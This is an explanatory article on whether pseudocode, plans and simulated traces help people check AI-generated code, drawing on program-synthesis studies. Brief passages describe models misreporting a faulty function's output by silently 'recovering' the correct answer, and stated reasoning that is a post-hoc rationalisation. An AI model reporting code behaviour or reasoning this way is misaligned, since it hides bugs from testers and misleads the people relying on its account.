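# Pseudocode as a check on AI-generated code: evidence from program synthesis

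## What pseudocode, plans and traces are, and how they can go wrong

Pseudocode is a step-by-step description of an algorithm. It is structured like a program but has no fixed syntax, and computers can't run it directly. Programmers use it in textbooks and research papers, and to sketch a program before writing the code. A language model asked for a program may now also write a plan or pseudocode first, then the code, and then perhaps an explanation of what the code does.

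The text that accompanies generated code is much easier to read than the code itself. *Décalage* (Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues, 2026), a study of code from small language models, reports that developers usually read the model's reasoning first, and that this affects how much they trust the code. That trust is justified only if the text helps them tell a working program from a broken one. Even a text that is clear, sensible and correct about the problem may not do this.

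### One small task, from request to trace

Suppose a user asks a model for a function that takes a list of whole numbers and a number k, and returns the largest sum of k neighbouring numbers. For the list 4, 1, 2, 7 and k = 2, the neighbouring pairs add up to 5, 3 and 9, so the right answer is 9. The user's request is the specification, a statement of what the program must do, against which someone can judge the code. Specifications may be formal, in mathematical notation, or informal like this one. Informal specifications tend to leave some cases undefined, such as what this function should return when k is larger than the length of the list.

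The model might begin with a plan:

1. Add up the first k numbers.
2. Move along the list one place at a time, updating the sum.
3. Return the largest sum found on the way.

A plan lists the steps of a solution in order, in ordinary language. It is written before the code and is usually less detailed than pseudocode. In *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had some models write plans for others to turn into code. They distinguish the plan, which contains only the resulting solution, from the thinking that led to it, which may include false starts, alternatives and second thoughts. They instructed the planning model to leave out deliberation, uncertainty and discarded approaches, so a reader cannot tell from the plan whether the model hesitated over a step.

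Pseudocode for the same method goes further into detail:

```
window ← sum of the first k numbers
best ← window
for each later number in the list:
    add that number to window
    subtract the number that drops out at the other end
    if window > best then best ← window
return best
```

The variable `window` holds the sum of the k numbers currently in view. Plans and pseudocode are both intermediate representations, which are any forms a task takes between the request and the final program. The two can overlap. The plans that Wang and colleagues asked for also cover data structures and control flow (the order in which steps run and repeat), which pseudocode traditionally describes.

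Then comes the program, in Python:

```python
def largest_sum(nums, k):
    window = sum(nums[:k])
    best = window
    for i in range(k, len(nums) - 1):
        window = window + nums[i] - nums[i - k]
        if window > best:
            best = window
    return best
```

This function is wrong because the extra `- 1` makes the loop skip the last number. Python numbers the positions in a list from 0, so the last of four numbers is at position 3. `range(a, b)` already stops one short of `b`, so `b` should be `len(nums)`. Programmers call this an off-by-one error, and it is easy to make because the last position is `len(nums) - 1`.

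A trace is a written record of the steps by which a program, or a model reasoning about it, supposedly reaches a result. The table below shows two traces for the list 4, 1, 2, 7 with k = 2. One comes from direct execution, which means running the Python on an interpreter. The other comes from simulated execution, in which a language model reasons through code or pseudocode to work out what it would output. Here the model follows the pseudocode.

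| Step | Python, direct execution | Pseudocode, simulated execution |
|---|---|---|
| Start | window 5, best 5 | window 5, best 5 |
| 2 enters, 4 leaves | window 3, best 5 | window 3, best 5 |
| 7 enters, 1 leaves | does not happen | window 9, best 9 |
| Result | 5 | 9 |

The simulation gives the right answer to the request, 9, and the program gives the wrong one. Working out the correct output for a test input from the problem description, as was done here, is called test output prediction. A tester can use the predicted output to judge code when there is no trusted program to compare it with. However, a correct prediction would not reveal the fault on the list 7, 4, 1, 2. The largest pair comes at the start, so the faulty function returns the correct answer, 11, and passes the test. When wrong code passes its tests, the result is called a false pass.

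### Implementation errors and execution hallucinations

The stray `- 1` is an implementation error, a mistake in turning a correct idea into code. Wrong indices, misused library calls and forgotten edge cases are others. *DUET* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), whose experiment ran code and pseudocode side by side, gives a less obvious example from GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 OpenAI model. The task was to make an array come as early as possible in dictionary order by swapping numbers that differ by no more than a set limit. The pseudocode had the right method: group the numbers that can reach one another's places through a chain of swaps, sort each group, and put the sorted values back in the group's positions. The code sorted the values but filled the positions in the order its search had found them, so a small number could land to the right of a larger one. Sorting the positions as well would have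 fixed the error.

A model that simulates a program can go wrong in a different way. An execution hallucination is a plausible but wrong step in a simulated execution. In the running example, the model might reach the last number and write that 7 enters and 2 leaves, which gives 3 + 7 − 2 = 8. The arithmetic is fine. The wrong number has left the window. Han and colleagues show a real one on the string 2245047, where the task is to delete as few digits as possible so that 25 divides what remains. The pseudocode was correct. The model, working through it, located two zeros in a string that has one, decided that the number already ended in 00, and answered that no deletion was necessary. (The last two digits are 47; removing them leaves 22450, which 25 does divide.)

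An implementation error recurs on every run that reaches the faulty code, whereas an execution hallucination occurs in one simulation and may not recur in a second attempt at the same input. Someone who sees only a wrong final number, such as 5 or 8 instead of 9, cannot tell which kind of mistake produced it.

### What pseudocode leaves out

Researchers call pseudocode error-tolerant, or "error-resilient" in Han and colleagues' wording, because many of the small slips that ruin a program can't occur in it. They split writing code into two operations, p, which turns a problem description d into pseudocode p(d), and t, which translates the pseudocode into a program t(p(d)). The result of running the program depends on both operations, while the result of simulating the pseudocode depends on p and a careful simulation, which avoids the faults that t introduces (bad syntax, crashes, wrong indices).

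The running example shows where this tolerance comes from. The bug is in the position arithmetic, `len(nums) - 1`, and the pseudocode has no such arithmetic. Its loop covers "each later number in the list", which doesn't specify an end position. Similarly, "the number that drops out at the other end" has to become `nums[i - k]` in Python, and could as easily have become `nums[i - k + 1]`. The coder works out these positions once, when writing the program, but a model simulating the pseudocode has to work them out again at every step. The slip that gave 8 happened while the model was doing this.

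Lamport (2009), in *The PlusCal Algorithm Language*, grants that pseudocode is the customary way to leave out details irrelevant to the algorithm. He objects that it "has no precise meaning" and that people can check it only by hand, which he considers a notoriously poor way to find errors. In the array case, for example, the pseudocode had the sorted values go back into the group's positions without specifying the order of those positions, and Han and colleagues describe sorting the positions as an implicit requirement. A sympathetic reader would go from left to right, but code that used another order would arguably break no written instruction. This vagueness is also an obstacle to translation validation, a technique from compiler research that proves, for each translation, that the output program behaves as its source allows.

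Reading pseudocode that omits such details cannot reveal mistakes in them, because the pseudocode is just as correct when the function is faulty as when it is repaired. Reading it alongside the code might, since "each later number" conflicts with a loop that skips the last one. But the reader notices the conflict only after working out where `range` stops, which is the work the pseudocode should save. Comparing outputs looks more promising. The simulation gives 9 and the program gives 5, which shows that something is wrong without anyone checking an index. However, the outputs differ only on a list where the bug matters, and the difference alone does not show whether the mistake is in the program, the pseudocode or the simulation.

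### Three meanings of "faithful"

Much of the research on these texts is about whether they are faithful. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers confuse definitions of the term. Some call an output faithful if it reflects the user's input, while others call reasoning faithful if its steps capture the model's internal decision process. For code, faithfulness involves at least three questions that need separate answers.

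Plan-code agreement means that the code does what the plan or stated reasoning describes. A reader can check it by comparing the two, without knowing anything about the model. In the example, the code follows the pseudocode except that it skips the last number. Code can agree with its plan and still be incorrect. If the plan had been to skip the last number, the same function would agree with it fully and still fail the request. Researchers often measure something narrower than full agreement. When the reasoning mentions a check, Mahmud and colleagues test whether the function contains some recognisable check, such as a size comparison, and they point out that it need not be the one the reasoning named.

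Trace accuracy is whether a trace matches the real run, which can be checked by running the code and recording its variables. The simulated trace in the table follows the pseudocode accurately but would be inaccurate for the Python, even though it ends in the correct answer. A model asked to trace the Python could easily produce this same trace by following the function's obvious purpose instead of what its fourth line does.

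A model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer, as a faithful explanation only if it identifies the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. Otherwise, it may be a post-hoc rationalisation, a set of plausible steps towards a conclusion the model reached some other way. For example, sliding a window along a list is a textbook exercise, so a model might reproduce the function from memory and supply the plan that usually goes with it. The plan and code would agree even though the plan had no part in producing the code.

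Consistency alone cannot settle this last question, because an observer who sees only a consistent chain of steps cannot tell real step-by-step reasoning from an explanation made up afterwards (*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, 2026). In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) therefore test whether a model depends on its intermediate steps by changing them. In one task, a model traces a short Python function variable by variable and then predicts its output; the researchers change one value in the trace and check whether the prediction changes to match. In the simulated trace above, one could change the window from 3 to 30 after the second step. A model that relies on the trace should then compute 30 + 7 − 1 and answer 36, while a model that goes back to the list will still answer 9. Other researchers only check whether the text mentions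 a factor they know to be involved, so *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) treats mention and dependence as separate constructs.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a trace can pass the dependence test and still be wrong, because the model can rely on mistaken steps. For someone who only wants to know whether a program works, plan-code agreement and trace accuracy matter more than dependence, because even a rationalisation is useful if it describes the code correctly. Dependence matters when people use the text to understand the model itself, for instance to predict how it will handle the next task.

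### Text before the code and text derived from it

A plan or pseudocode written before the code can shape it, because a model generates text in order and the plan is part of its input when it writes the program. The code can still depart from the plan, and a mismatch suggests that an error occurred between the two. In the running example, the pseudocode still covers every later number, as intended, but the corresponding code does not.

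An explanation that a model derives from finished code cannot have guided that code, and its usefulness depends on how closely the model reads the code. A model that reads the faulty function closely would write that it considers every group of k neighbouring numbers except the last one in the list, and a developer would spot the bug at once. A model that relies on the function's name and familiar structure will write that it returns the largest sum of k neighbouring numbers, which describes the request and hides the bug. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) deals with a more serious error, in which a fluent explanation describes a different algorithm from the one in the code.

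### Pass@1 and majority voting

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) counts a program as correct if it passes a set of unit tests, which run it on chosen inputs and check the results. A faulty program that passes the tests is therefore also counted as correct. The paper's pass@k score is the share of problems for which at least one of k generated programs passes, so pass@1 is the share for which a single generated program passes.

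Majority voting uses several samples to choose one answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) takes the most common final answer, on the idea that correct lines of reasoning agree with each other more often than mistaken ones do. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (Launer, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applies this to programs by running all the candidates on the same inputs and picking the one whose outputs agree most with the others'. If three candidates return 9, 9 and 5 for the list 4, 1, 2, 7, the vote goes to 9, but it would go to the wrong answer, 5, if two of the three contained the stray `- 1`.

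## How errors enter when plans are turned into programs

Before language models wrote their own plans, researchers built systems that translated human-written pseudocode into programs one line at a time. This makes it possible to find the line that went wrong and investigate why.

### Translating pseudocode line by line

For *SPoC* (2019), Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues collected 18,356 C++ programs that had solved easy problems on the competitive programming site Codeforces. The programs average 14.7 lines, and each comes with tests. The researchers paid 59 crowdworkers to describe each line in words, such as "read n elements into A". The task was to rebuild a working program from these descriptions.

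A small neural translation model generates 100 candidate code lines for each line of pseudocode and gives each candidate a probability. A program combines one candidate per line, and its score is the product of their probabilities. Best-first search tries programs in descending order of score. It starts with the top candidate for every line, compiles the program and runs it on the public tests. If the program fails, the search queues every variant that switches one line to its next candidate, then tries the highest-scoring program in the queue. Suppose a program has two lines, and the candidates have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the first line and 0.6 and 0.4 for the second. The search tries the pair that scores 0.54, then the pair that scores 0.36, so it changes the less certain line first. The search stops when a program passes the public tests or the budget runs out. A program counts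 as correct only if it also passes hidden tests.

The translator's top candidate was right for 84–87% of lines, but errors add up over a program. If each line had an independent 85% chance of being right, a 15-line program would be entirely right only 9% of the time. In practice, every top candidate was correct in 18.2% of programs for unfamiliar problems and in 32.0% of programs whose descriptions came from unfamiliar workers. Searching through up to 100 programs raised the overall success rate from about 25% to 44.7%.

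Most failures were easy to notice, because 88.7% were programs that did not compile. One worker wrote "if s is half", meaning the text `s` equals the word "half". The translator ranked `s / 2 == 0` and `s % 2 == 0` higher, though neither makes sense for text. The search used up 1,511 attempts, many of them on these candidates.

In *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation*, Zhong, Stern and Klein (2020) ruled out many such programs before compiling them. They first searched for likely scaffolds, which are outlines that record each line's control structure (such as a loop or an `if`) and the variables it declares or uses. In each scaffold, the braces had to match, every variable had to exist before its first use, and no block could declare a variable twice. They then filled each scaffold with candidate lines that fit. This method solved 55.1% of problems in the same dataset within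 100 attempts.

A search cannot succeed if any line lacks a correct candidate. In 32% of programs, at least one line had no candidate that did the same job as the original code. Zhong and colleagues picked 200 of these lines at random and worked out by hand why the top candidate was wrong. The shares they published for each cause add up to 99%.

| Cause | Share | Pseudocode | Original code | Translator's code |
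|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong translation of clear pseudocode | 47.5% | let value1, value2, val, a, b be integers with val = 0 | `int value1, value2, val, a, b = 0;` | `int value1, value2, val = 0, a, b;` |
| Ambiguous pseudocode (mostly unclear types) | 13% | letter - a + A | `letter - 'a' + 'A'` | `'letter' - a + A` |
| Wrong pseudocode: misspelt variable | 15% | if lfg = 1 | `if (flg == 1)` | `if (lfg == 1)` |
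| Wrong pseudocode: wrong instruction | 23.5% | set ans = 25*length of s | `ans += (25 * s.length());` | `int ans = 25 * s.length();` |

Wrong pseudocode accounts for 38.5% of these lines, although the workers had a correct program in front of them as they wrote. The true share may be higher. In the example Zhong and colleagues give of a wrong translation, the original program sets `b` to 0, but the pseudocode sets `val` to 0 and so does the translator. Judging by the text alone, the translation was correct and the error was in the pseudocode.

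A person who reads "if lfg = 1" next to a variable named `flg` would correct the spelling, but the translator could not because it processed one line at a time. A current model processes the whole text, so it would probably fix the spelling and could often work out that `a` is a letter and not a variable. The wrong instruction is harder to repair because "set ans" is valid, and only someone who knows what the program is for would suspect that it should add to `ans` instead of replacing it.

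### One model plans and another codes

Current models write the plan as well as the code, so a program's failure could come from either step. Wang and colleagues separated the steps by giving them to different models. For each problem, a planner writes three independent plans. Its instructions forbid code, pseudocode and line-by-line translation of an imagined program. A coder then receives the problem and one plan, and writes one program. A given planner's three plans go to every coder, and the reported pass@1 is averaged over the three. The researchers switched off the models' optional thinking mode for both steps.

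Researchers grouped 13 models by size and paired every planner with every coder in its group on 175 Python problems from LiveCodeBench and 217 from Code2Bench. In 27 of 44 cases, a coder did at least as well with another model's plans as with its own. Evidently, a model does not need to have written a plan to use it. The quality of the planner matters more, since in nine of ten comparisons the same planner was best for every coder in the group.

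The LiveCodeBench scores below, in percent, show how much a strong planner can raise results. GPT-5.6-Sol is a large OpenAI model, and the numbers in the smaller models' names are their sizes in billions of parameters.

| Coder | No plan | Own plan | Plan by GPT-5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.86 | 17.14 | 26.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.57 | 24.95 | 50.10 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.86 | 48.19 | 68.00 |
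| Qwen3.8-27B | 58.29 | not tested | 71.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.14 | 56.57 | 72.95 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 65.71 | 66.86 | 66.86 |

Both 27B coders scored higher than GPT-5.6-Sol when all three worked from GPT-5.6-Sol's plans. The right-hand column also gives a rough idea of how many errors enter during coding, since scores range from 26.10 to 72.95 even though every row uses the same plans. The weaker coders must therefore have failed many times despite having a usable plan, although a strong coder, which is also given the problem, may have repaired some bad plans.

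A model can plan a solution correctly and still fail to code it, as happened on one LiveCodeBench problem. The problem asks for a sum over all subsequences of a list that have at most k elements. Qwen3-8B planned to sort the list and count how often each number is the smallest or largest in a subsequence. This was the right idea, but its code for the plan failed. Ministral-3-8B wrote correct code from the same plan. Ministral's own plan used a different method, and neither model wrote a working program from it.

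The comparison behind the 27 of 44 cases leaves out coding without a plan. On LiveCodeBench, eight of the 14 models that tried their own plans scored lower with them than without any plan, and on Code2Bench nine did. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost more than eight points on LiveCodeBench when it used its own plans. A weaker planner can also lower a stronger coder's score. Qwen3.8-27B fell from 58.29 to 50.86 when it worked from Qwen3.5-27B's plans.

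### Why some plans help and others mislead

Older experiments had already found small or negative effects from writing an intermediate solution before the final program. In *Assessing Code Generation with Intermediate Languages*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with eleven models on HumanEval-X, which adapts a standard set of 164 short problems to five programming languages. Averaged over the larger models, a solution sketch in ordinary language raised the pass rate in all five languages, by 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points. Pseudocode raised it only in Java and lowered it in the other four. The effect on a single model could be large in either direction. Writing pseudocode first raised GPT-4's pass rate by 6.7 points in Java and lowered it by 14.6 in Rust.

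They also asked whether a correct intermediate solution leads to a correct program, and found only a weak link. They suggest that the extra text, even when partly wrong, helps models the way step-by-step reasoning does. However, they measured this link only for intermediate solutions in other programming languages, which can be tested for correctness, not for pseudocode or plans. When they supplied a correct solution in another language, the GPT models' pass rate rose by 21.6% on average, so the content mattered at least for those models.

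Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to Itself While Coding*, tested the content of such text directly. They took the comments that a strong model had put at the top of its program, which describe the method much as a plan does, and placed them at the start of a weaker model's answer. On LiveCodeBench problems that the strong model had solved, these comments raised the weaker models' pass@1 by 17.2 points on average. The researchers then had a model make each comment block wrong in one place, by changing the name of the algorithm or one key step while keeping the length and tone. The gain disappeared:

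| Weaker model | No supplied comments | Correct comments | One error added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6 | 70.8 | 48.2 |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 43.9 | 58.3 | 41.9 |
| CodeGeeX4-9B | 26.4 | 52.3 | 28.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 71.3 | 85.2 | 74.2 |

The error tolerance of pseudocode therefore does not extend to the method itself, where a mistake passes into the program. (The same mistake can also reach the tests, if a model writes those from the plan too.)

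A model's own plan often does not help it write code, because the plan is usually wrong when the model cannot solve the problem and may be unnecessary when it can. Pan and colleagues tried nine instructions about comments on the four weaker models. Only one model improved significantly under any of them, and it gained about 24% as much as it had from the strong model's correct comments. They also asked two other models to plan before coding, and the changes ranged from −0.6 to +1.9 points, none significant.

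Even a good plan creates new chances for error. In *Review Beats Planning*, Miller (2026) paired a 32B general model as planner with a 14B coding model. On HumanEval+, which adds many more tests to the original 164 HumanEval problems, the coder scored 78.0% alone and 75.6% with plans, a difference of only four problems for one pair of models. Miller examined 15 problems that the coder had solved alone but failed with a plan. Twelve of these failures were implementation errors. In seven, the coder used a library function from the plan but did not import the library, and in five, it introduced a bug while carrying out a correct approach. The other three failures came from the plan itself. Two plans added unnecessary edge cases, and one "corrected" a parameter deliberately spelled `delimeter` in the problem, so the function no longer matched its required signature.

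The same planner was much more useful after the code existed. The score rose to 87.8% when the planner reviewed the coder's finished program against the problem and the coder then fixed the errors it found. A reviewer can point to a specific error, such as a missing import, which a planner can't do before the code is written.

### Debugging the plan before coding

If a wrong step cancels the benefit of a plan, it makes sense to check the steps before writing the program. The systems that try this have a model work through the plan on an example with a known answer.

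*Planning-Driven Programming* (Lei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called LPW, in which the model writes a plan and then follows it on each visible test, recording the result of every step. If the final result differs from the expected output, the model revises the plan. It then reviews the intermediate results and redoes the work if it finds a mistake. It writes code only after this review.

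In one of their examples, a function must return the k largest numbers of a list in ascending order. The plan is to sort the list in descending order and return the first k numbers in reverse. For −3, −4, 5 and k = 3, the model works out 5, −3, −4 and then −4, −3, 5, as the test requires. Its first program forgets the reversal and returns 5, −3, −4. LPW has the model compare the running program's values with those it recorded from the plan, and the model correctly concludes that the code never reversed the list. (It miscopies the program's output as 5, −4, −3 while doing so, which happens to do no harm.)

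On HumanEval, GPT-3.5's pass@1 was 74.4% with direct generation, 77.4% with an unchecked plan and 89.0% with LPW. For Phi-3, a smaller model, it was 36.0%, 40.8% and 76.8%. Much of the gain from LPW comes from repairing the code, which it may do up to 12 times. LDB, a debugging method that uses no plan and was allowed the same number of attempts, reached 82.9% with GPT-3.5 and 65.9% with Phi-3. The checked plan therefore seems to add closer to 6 points for GPT-3.5 and 11 for Phi-3, though LPW and LDB differ in more than the plan.

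*Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs Through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (Stein, Hodel and colleagues, presented at the planning conference ICAPS in 2026) applies the idea to pseudocode. Its programs must produce a list of valid actions for every task of a certain type, such as delivering packages by truck and aeroplane. A model writes pseudocode for the general method and then follows it on six small tasks. VAL, a conventional program that checks action lists against the rules, reports any illegal action. The model then identifies the part of the pseudocode responsible and revises it, for up to five rounds. In the delivery example, VAL rejected an attempt to load a package onto an aeroplane because the package was still in the truck. The pseudocode had no step for unloading it, so the model added one.

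The full system also writes several versions of the program and debugs those. Across 17 types of task, it raised the average share of tasks solved by 12 to 23 percentage points for the four models tested. To isolate the effect of debugging the pseudocode, Stein and colleagues removed that step for three of the models. GPT-4o's average fell from 60% to 49% and Qwen3-Thinking's from 64% to 59%, but Llama 3.3's rose from 48% to 50%. A weakness they acknowledge may explain the mixed result. VAL judges the actions correctly, but the model may produce an illegal action by misreading sound pseudocode, and then "fix" a step that was right. How often this happens depends on how accurately the model simulates execution.

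### Passing tests and following the plan

Almost all of these scores count programs that pass tests or tasks that programs solve, so they measure whether a plan was useful rather than whether the code matches it. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, for example, a coder can pass by ignoring a bad plan or fail by following it exactly. When Pan and colleagues shuffled the lines of the correct comments, the weaker models kept 68% of the gain, which suggests that they used the lines more as separate hints than as a sequence of steps.

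In *Pseudo2CodeQA*, Rahman, Koana and Danish (2026) score how closely code follows pseudocode. Their benchmark has 300 everyday programming tasks, each with a description, pseudocode, a reference program and tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the pseudocode, and human evaluators checked the reference programs by running them. GPT-5 then graded generated code from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including correctness and adherence to the pseudocode. Code scored 4.31 overall when Gemini wrote it directly, and 4.78 when a pipeline had Gemini write pseudocode first. The pipeline also generated tests and ran the code on them, so the gain may not come from the pseudocode. A cleaner comparison would give a model the description, the pseudocode or both. The benchmark allows this, but the published results do not include it.

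Two people also graded 100 of the tasks, 50 each, with the same scale:

| Difficulty | Adherence to pseudocode | Correctness | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4.96 | 4.99 | 97% |
| Medium | 4.83 | 4.88 | 86% |
| Hard | 4.70 | 4.69 | 71% |

On the hard tasks, the code failed 29% of its tests while the graders gave it nearly full marks for both adherence and correctness. Either the pseudocode was wrong in places and the code followed it, or the code departed from it in details the graders overlooked. It is unclear from the scores which happened. In either case, a person comparing the code with its pseudocode would have found little to object to.

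## How reliably language models can run a program by reasoning

If a person compares code with its pseudocode and finds no fault, they can then run the code, have a language model simulate the pseudocode, and compare the outputs. LPW and similar systems already have models follow plans this way. The comparison is useful only if the model usually simulates the steps correctly, because a mistake in the simulation can look like a bug in the code.

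### Early systems that simulated pseudocode

In scratchpad prompting, a technique from 2021, a model simulates a program by writing down the values of its variables after each step. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Code*, combined this with a real interpreter. Python does exact arithmetic but has no function for detecting sarcasm, while a language model can judge sarcasm but slips in long calculations. In Chain of Code, the model writes a program that may call functions nobody has defined, such as `is_sarcastic`. The system then works through the program one line at a time:

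1. Python tries to run the line. If that works, it updates the program state, which is the current value of every variable.
2. If Python reports an error, the language model reads the question, the earlier lines and the past states, and writes the next state itself.
3. Python continues from that state with the next line.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with three lines:

```python
answer = 0
answer += is_sarcastic("you don't say")
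answer += 1
```

Python sets `answer` to 0 but fails on the next line because `is_sarcastic` does not exist. The model judges the sentence sarcastic and writes that `answer` is now 1. Python then adds 1, and the system returns 2.

They tested the method on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, with an older OpenAI model called text-davinci-003:

| Method | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 55 |
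| Step-by-step reasoning in words | 72 |
| Chain of Code | 84 |
| Same kind of program, Python only | 48 |
| Same kind of program, model only, writing out the state | 63 |

Python alone did badly because many of the programs contained lines it could not run. When the model simulated the whole program without Python, it scored lower than when it reasoned in words. On tasks where Python could run everything and each question needed the same code, Chain of Code scored nearly 100%. Simulation therefore helped with lines Python could not run, but was a poor substitute for Python on the others.

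*Language Models as Compilers* (Chae and colleagues, 2024) used no interpreter. A model first analyses what a few questions of one type have in common and writes pseudocode that covers the whole type. For each new question, it then simulates this pseudocode, including the lines that print intermediate results. For example, one type of question gives a series of walking directions and asks whether the walker ends up at the starting point. The pseudocode can track the walker's position and direction, so the model only has to update them after each instruction. On seven algorithmic tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, this method worked better than reasoning afresh about each question, and pseudocode guided the models better than a plan in ordinary language.

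*Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models* (2024) tested how accurately models follow code without an interpreter, which better answers alone do not show. The most capable models could simulate code, but memorisation sometimes interfered. A model that recognises a familiar algorithm may give its usual result and overlook a change in the code. The paper proposes a prompt, Chain of Simulation, which suppressed this memorisation and improved results on many of the tasks.

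### Reasoning in words, simulating code and running it

Models usually solve algorithmic problems better by writing and running a program than by reasoning in words. Writing the solution as code may help in itself, or the benefit may come from the interpreter, which carries out the steps without slips. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated these explanations by comparing three methods:

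- Reasoning in words: the model solves the problem step by step and may not use code.
- Simulated code: the model writes a Python program, reasons through it and gives the answer, all in one response.
- Executed code: Python runs that same program.

If writing code helps in itself, code should beat reasoning in words even when the model only simulates running it, but if the benefit comes from the interpreter, code should do better only when it is executed.

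The researchers used 40 tasks with answers that a computer can check, including arithmetic, text searches, shortest paths and hard optimisation problems. They gave 1,113 problems to six models, three times each. The models were Codestral, Mixtral-8x22B, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and 2.5. All six are smaller or older than the leading models of 2026.

The models solved 17.21% of the problems by reasoning in words, 17.37% by simulating code, and 48.84% when the code was executed. The difference between the first two is too small to distinguish from chance (95% confidence interval −0.30 to +0.61 percentage points). Running the program instead of simulating it added 31.47 points, which means the models could often write a correct program but could not trace its execution correctly.

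Executed code came out ahead for every model, by between 23.5 points (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 36.9 points (Codestral). The size of the gap also depended on the kind of problem:

| Problems | Words (%) | Simulated code (%) | Executed code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic (3 tasks) | 46.2 | 47.3 | 86.2 |
| Running time grows with the square of the input size (16 tasks) | 10.3 | 10.5 | 38.9 |
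| Hard optimisation and related problems (6 tasks) | 17.6 | 16.8 | 69.7 |
| Sorting, scheduling and similar (5 tasks) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The zeros in the last row are odd, because sorting a list in Python is trivial. They probably come from the tasks' question format or scoring. They lower all three averages but don't change which method has the highest average.

### Where the extra errors come from

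Tong and colleagues divide the difference between simulation and execution into two parts. Let C be the event that the program's real output is correct. Among the cases where C holds, let e be the share in which the simulation gives a wrong answer. Among the remaining cases, let r be the share in which the simulation gives the right answer.

Executed code is wrong exactly when C does not happen. Simulated code is wrong if the program is right and the model slips, or if the program is wrong and the model fails to recover:

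```
error of execution  = P(not C)
error of simulation = P(C) × e + P(not C) × (1 − r)
extra error         = P(C) × e − P(not C) × r
```

The last line is the second minus the first. Its first term is the harm from slips on good programs, and its second is the benefit of recovering from bad ones. In the experiment, the harm was 33.08% of all cases and the benefit 1.61%, which gives the 31.47-point gap.

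Since P(C) is 48.84%, e is 33.08 / 48.84, or about 68%. A tester who knew the right answers and judged programs by their simulated outputs would have rejected about two thirds of the correct results. The recovery rate r is 1.61 / 51.16, or about 3%. With the same e and r, simulation would beat execution only if fewer than about 4% of the programs gave correct outputs.

Tong and colleagues treat 1.61% as an upper bound on how often a model recovers from flawed code. A model may have ignored the program and solved the problem directly, which gives the same result as noticing a bug and correcting for it. The figure also includes cases where the program crashed or ran out of time, and the model only had to work out what it would have returned.

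Even a genuine recovery is a problem for someone who wants to check the code. In the earlier example, the faulty window function returns 5, but the correct answer is 9. If a model simulates the function and answers 9, Tong and colleagues would count this as a recovery. But the model has misreported the function's output, and a tester who relied on it would miss the bug.

In the other half of their analysis, they examined why code and words did equally well. They had models translate programs back into words, then gave the model this text along with the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 39.0% of the problems with no reasoning supplied, 56.5% with its original reasoning in words, and 52.0% with the translated program. Across the three models tested, the difference between original and translated reasoning was not significant, though Haiku solved fewer problems with the translation under every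 prompt they tried.

They also offer a mathematical account, which assumes that code and words contain the same core information and that words add only variation in phrasing unrelated to the answer. Under this assumption, no linear predictor can do worse with code than with words, because the extra variation can only add error. The proof is sound but depends heavily on the assumption, which fails if the code omits something the words include.

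Newer models narrow the gap. On a sample of 350 problems, GPT-5.4 scored 42.57% when reasoning in words, 41.43% with simulated code and 54.01% with executed code. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.73%, 73.42% and 77.54%, but these percentages are hard to compare. Its simulated-code score covers only 158 of the problems and its executed-code score only 138, so the two scores may come from different problems.

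### How errors add up over many steps

A simulation can fail even when each step is very likely to be right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it gets 100 steps right about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, this rises to about 90%. To reach 99%, the model would need to get 99.99% of steps right.

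Real simulations can depart from this formula. An error in a variable that the program later overwrites may not affect the output. A model may also skip steps, for example by writing a reversed string at once instead of tracing the loop that reverses it. And errors may cluster, so that a model simulates some programs reliably and fails repeatedly on others.

*An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler, 2026) measured how far language models get before their first mistake. A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer, with a tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time and a table of rules. Given the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, a rule specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. One example machine moves along the tape and replaces each S0 with S1 and each S1 with S0. The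 machines in the main test are random and have no familiar purpose, which makes it hard to skip steps.

The prompt splits each move, or transition, into seven small operations, such as finding the current state and looking up the matching rule. After every transition, a conventional program checks the tape and ends the run if the tape is wrong. The researchers tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 on 116 machines that stop after 8 to 128 transitions.

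Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but its score fell below 25% from 60 transitions onward. The score is the share of runs with no error up to that point, so it is misleading to say, as Lima and colleagues do, that the model predicted a correct transition only about a quarter of the time. If the error rate were constant, a model that got 97.7% of transitions right would complete 60 transitions without an error in about 25% of its runs, so the low score is compatible with a model that almost always applies a rule correctly.

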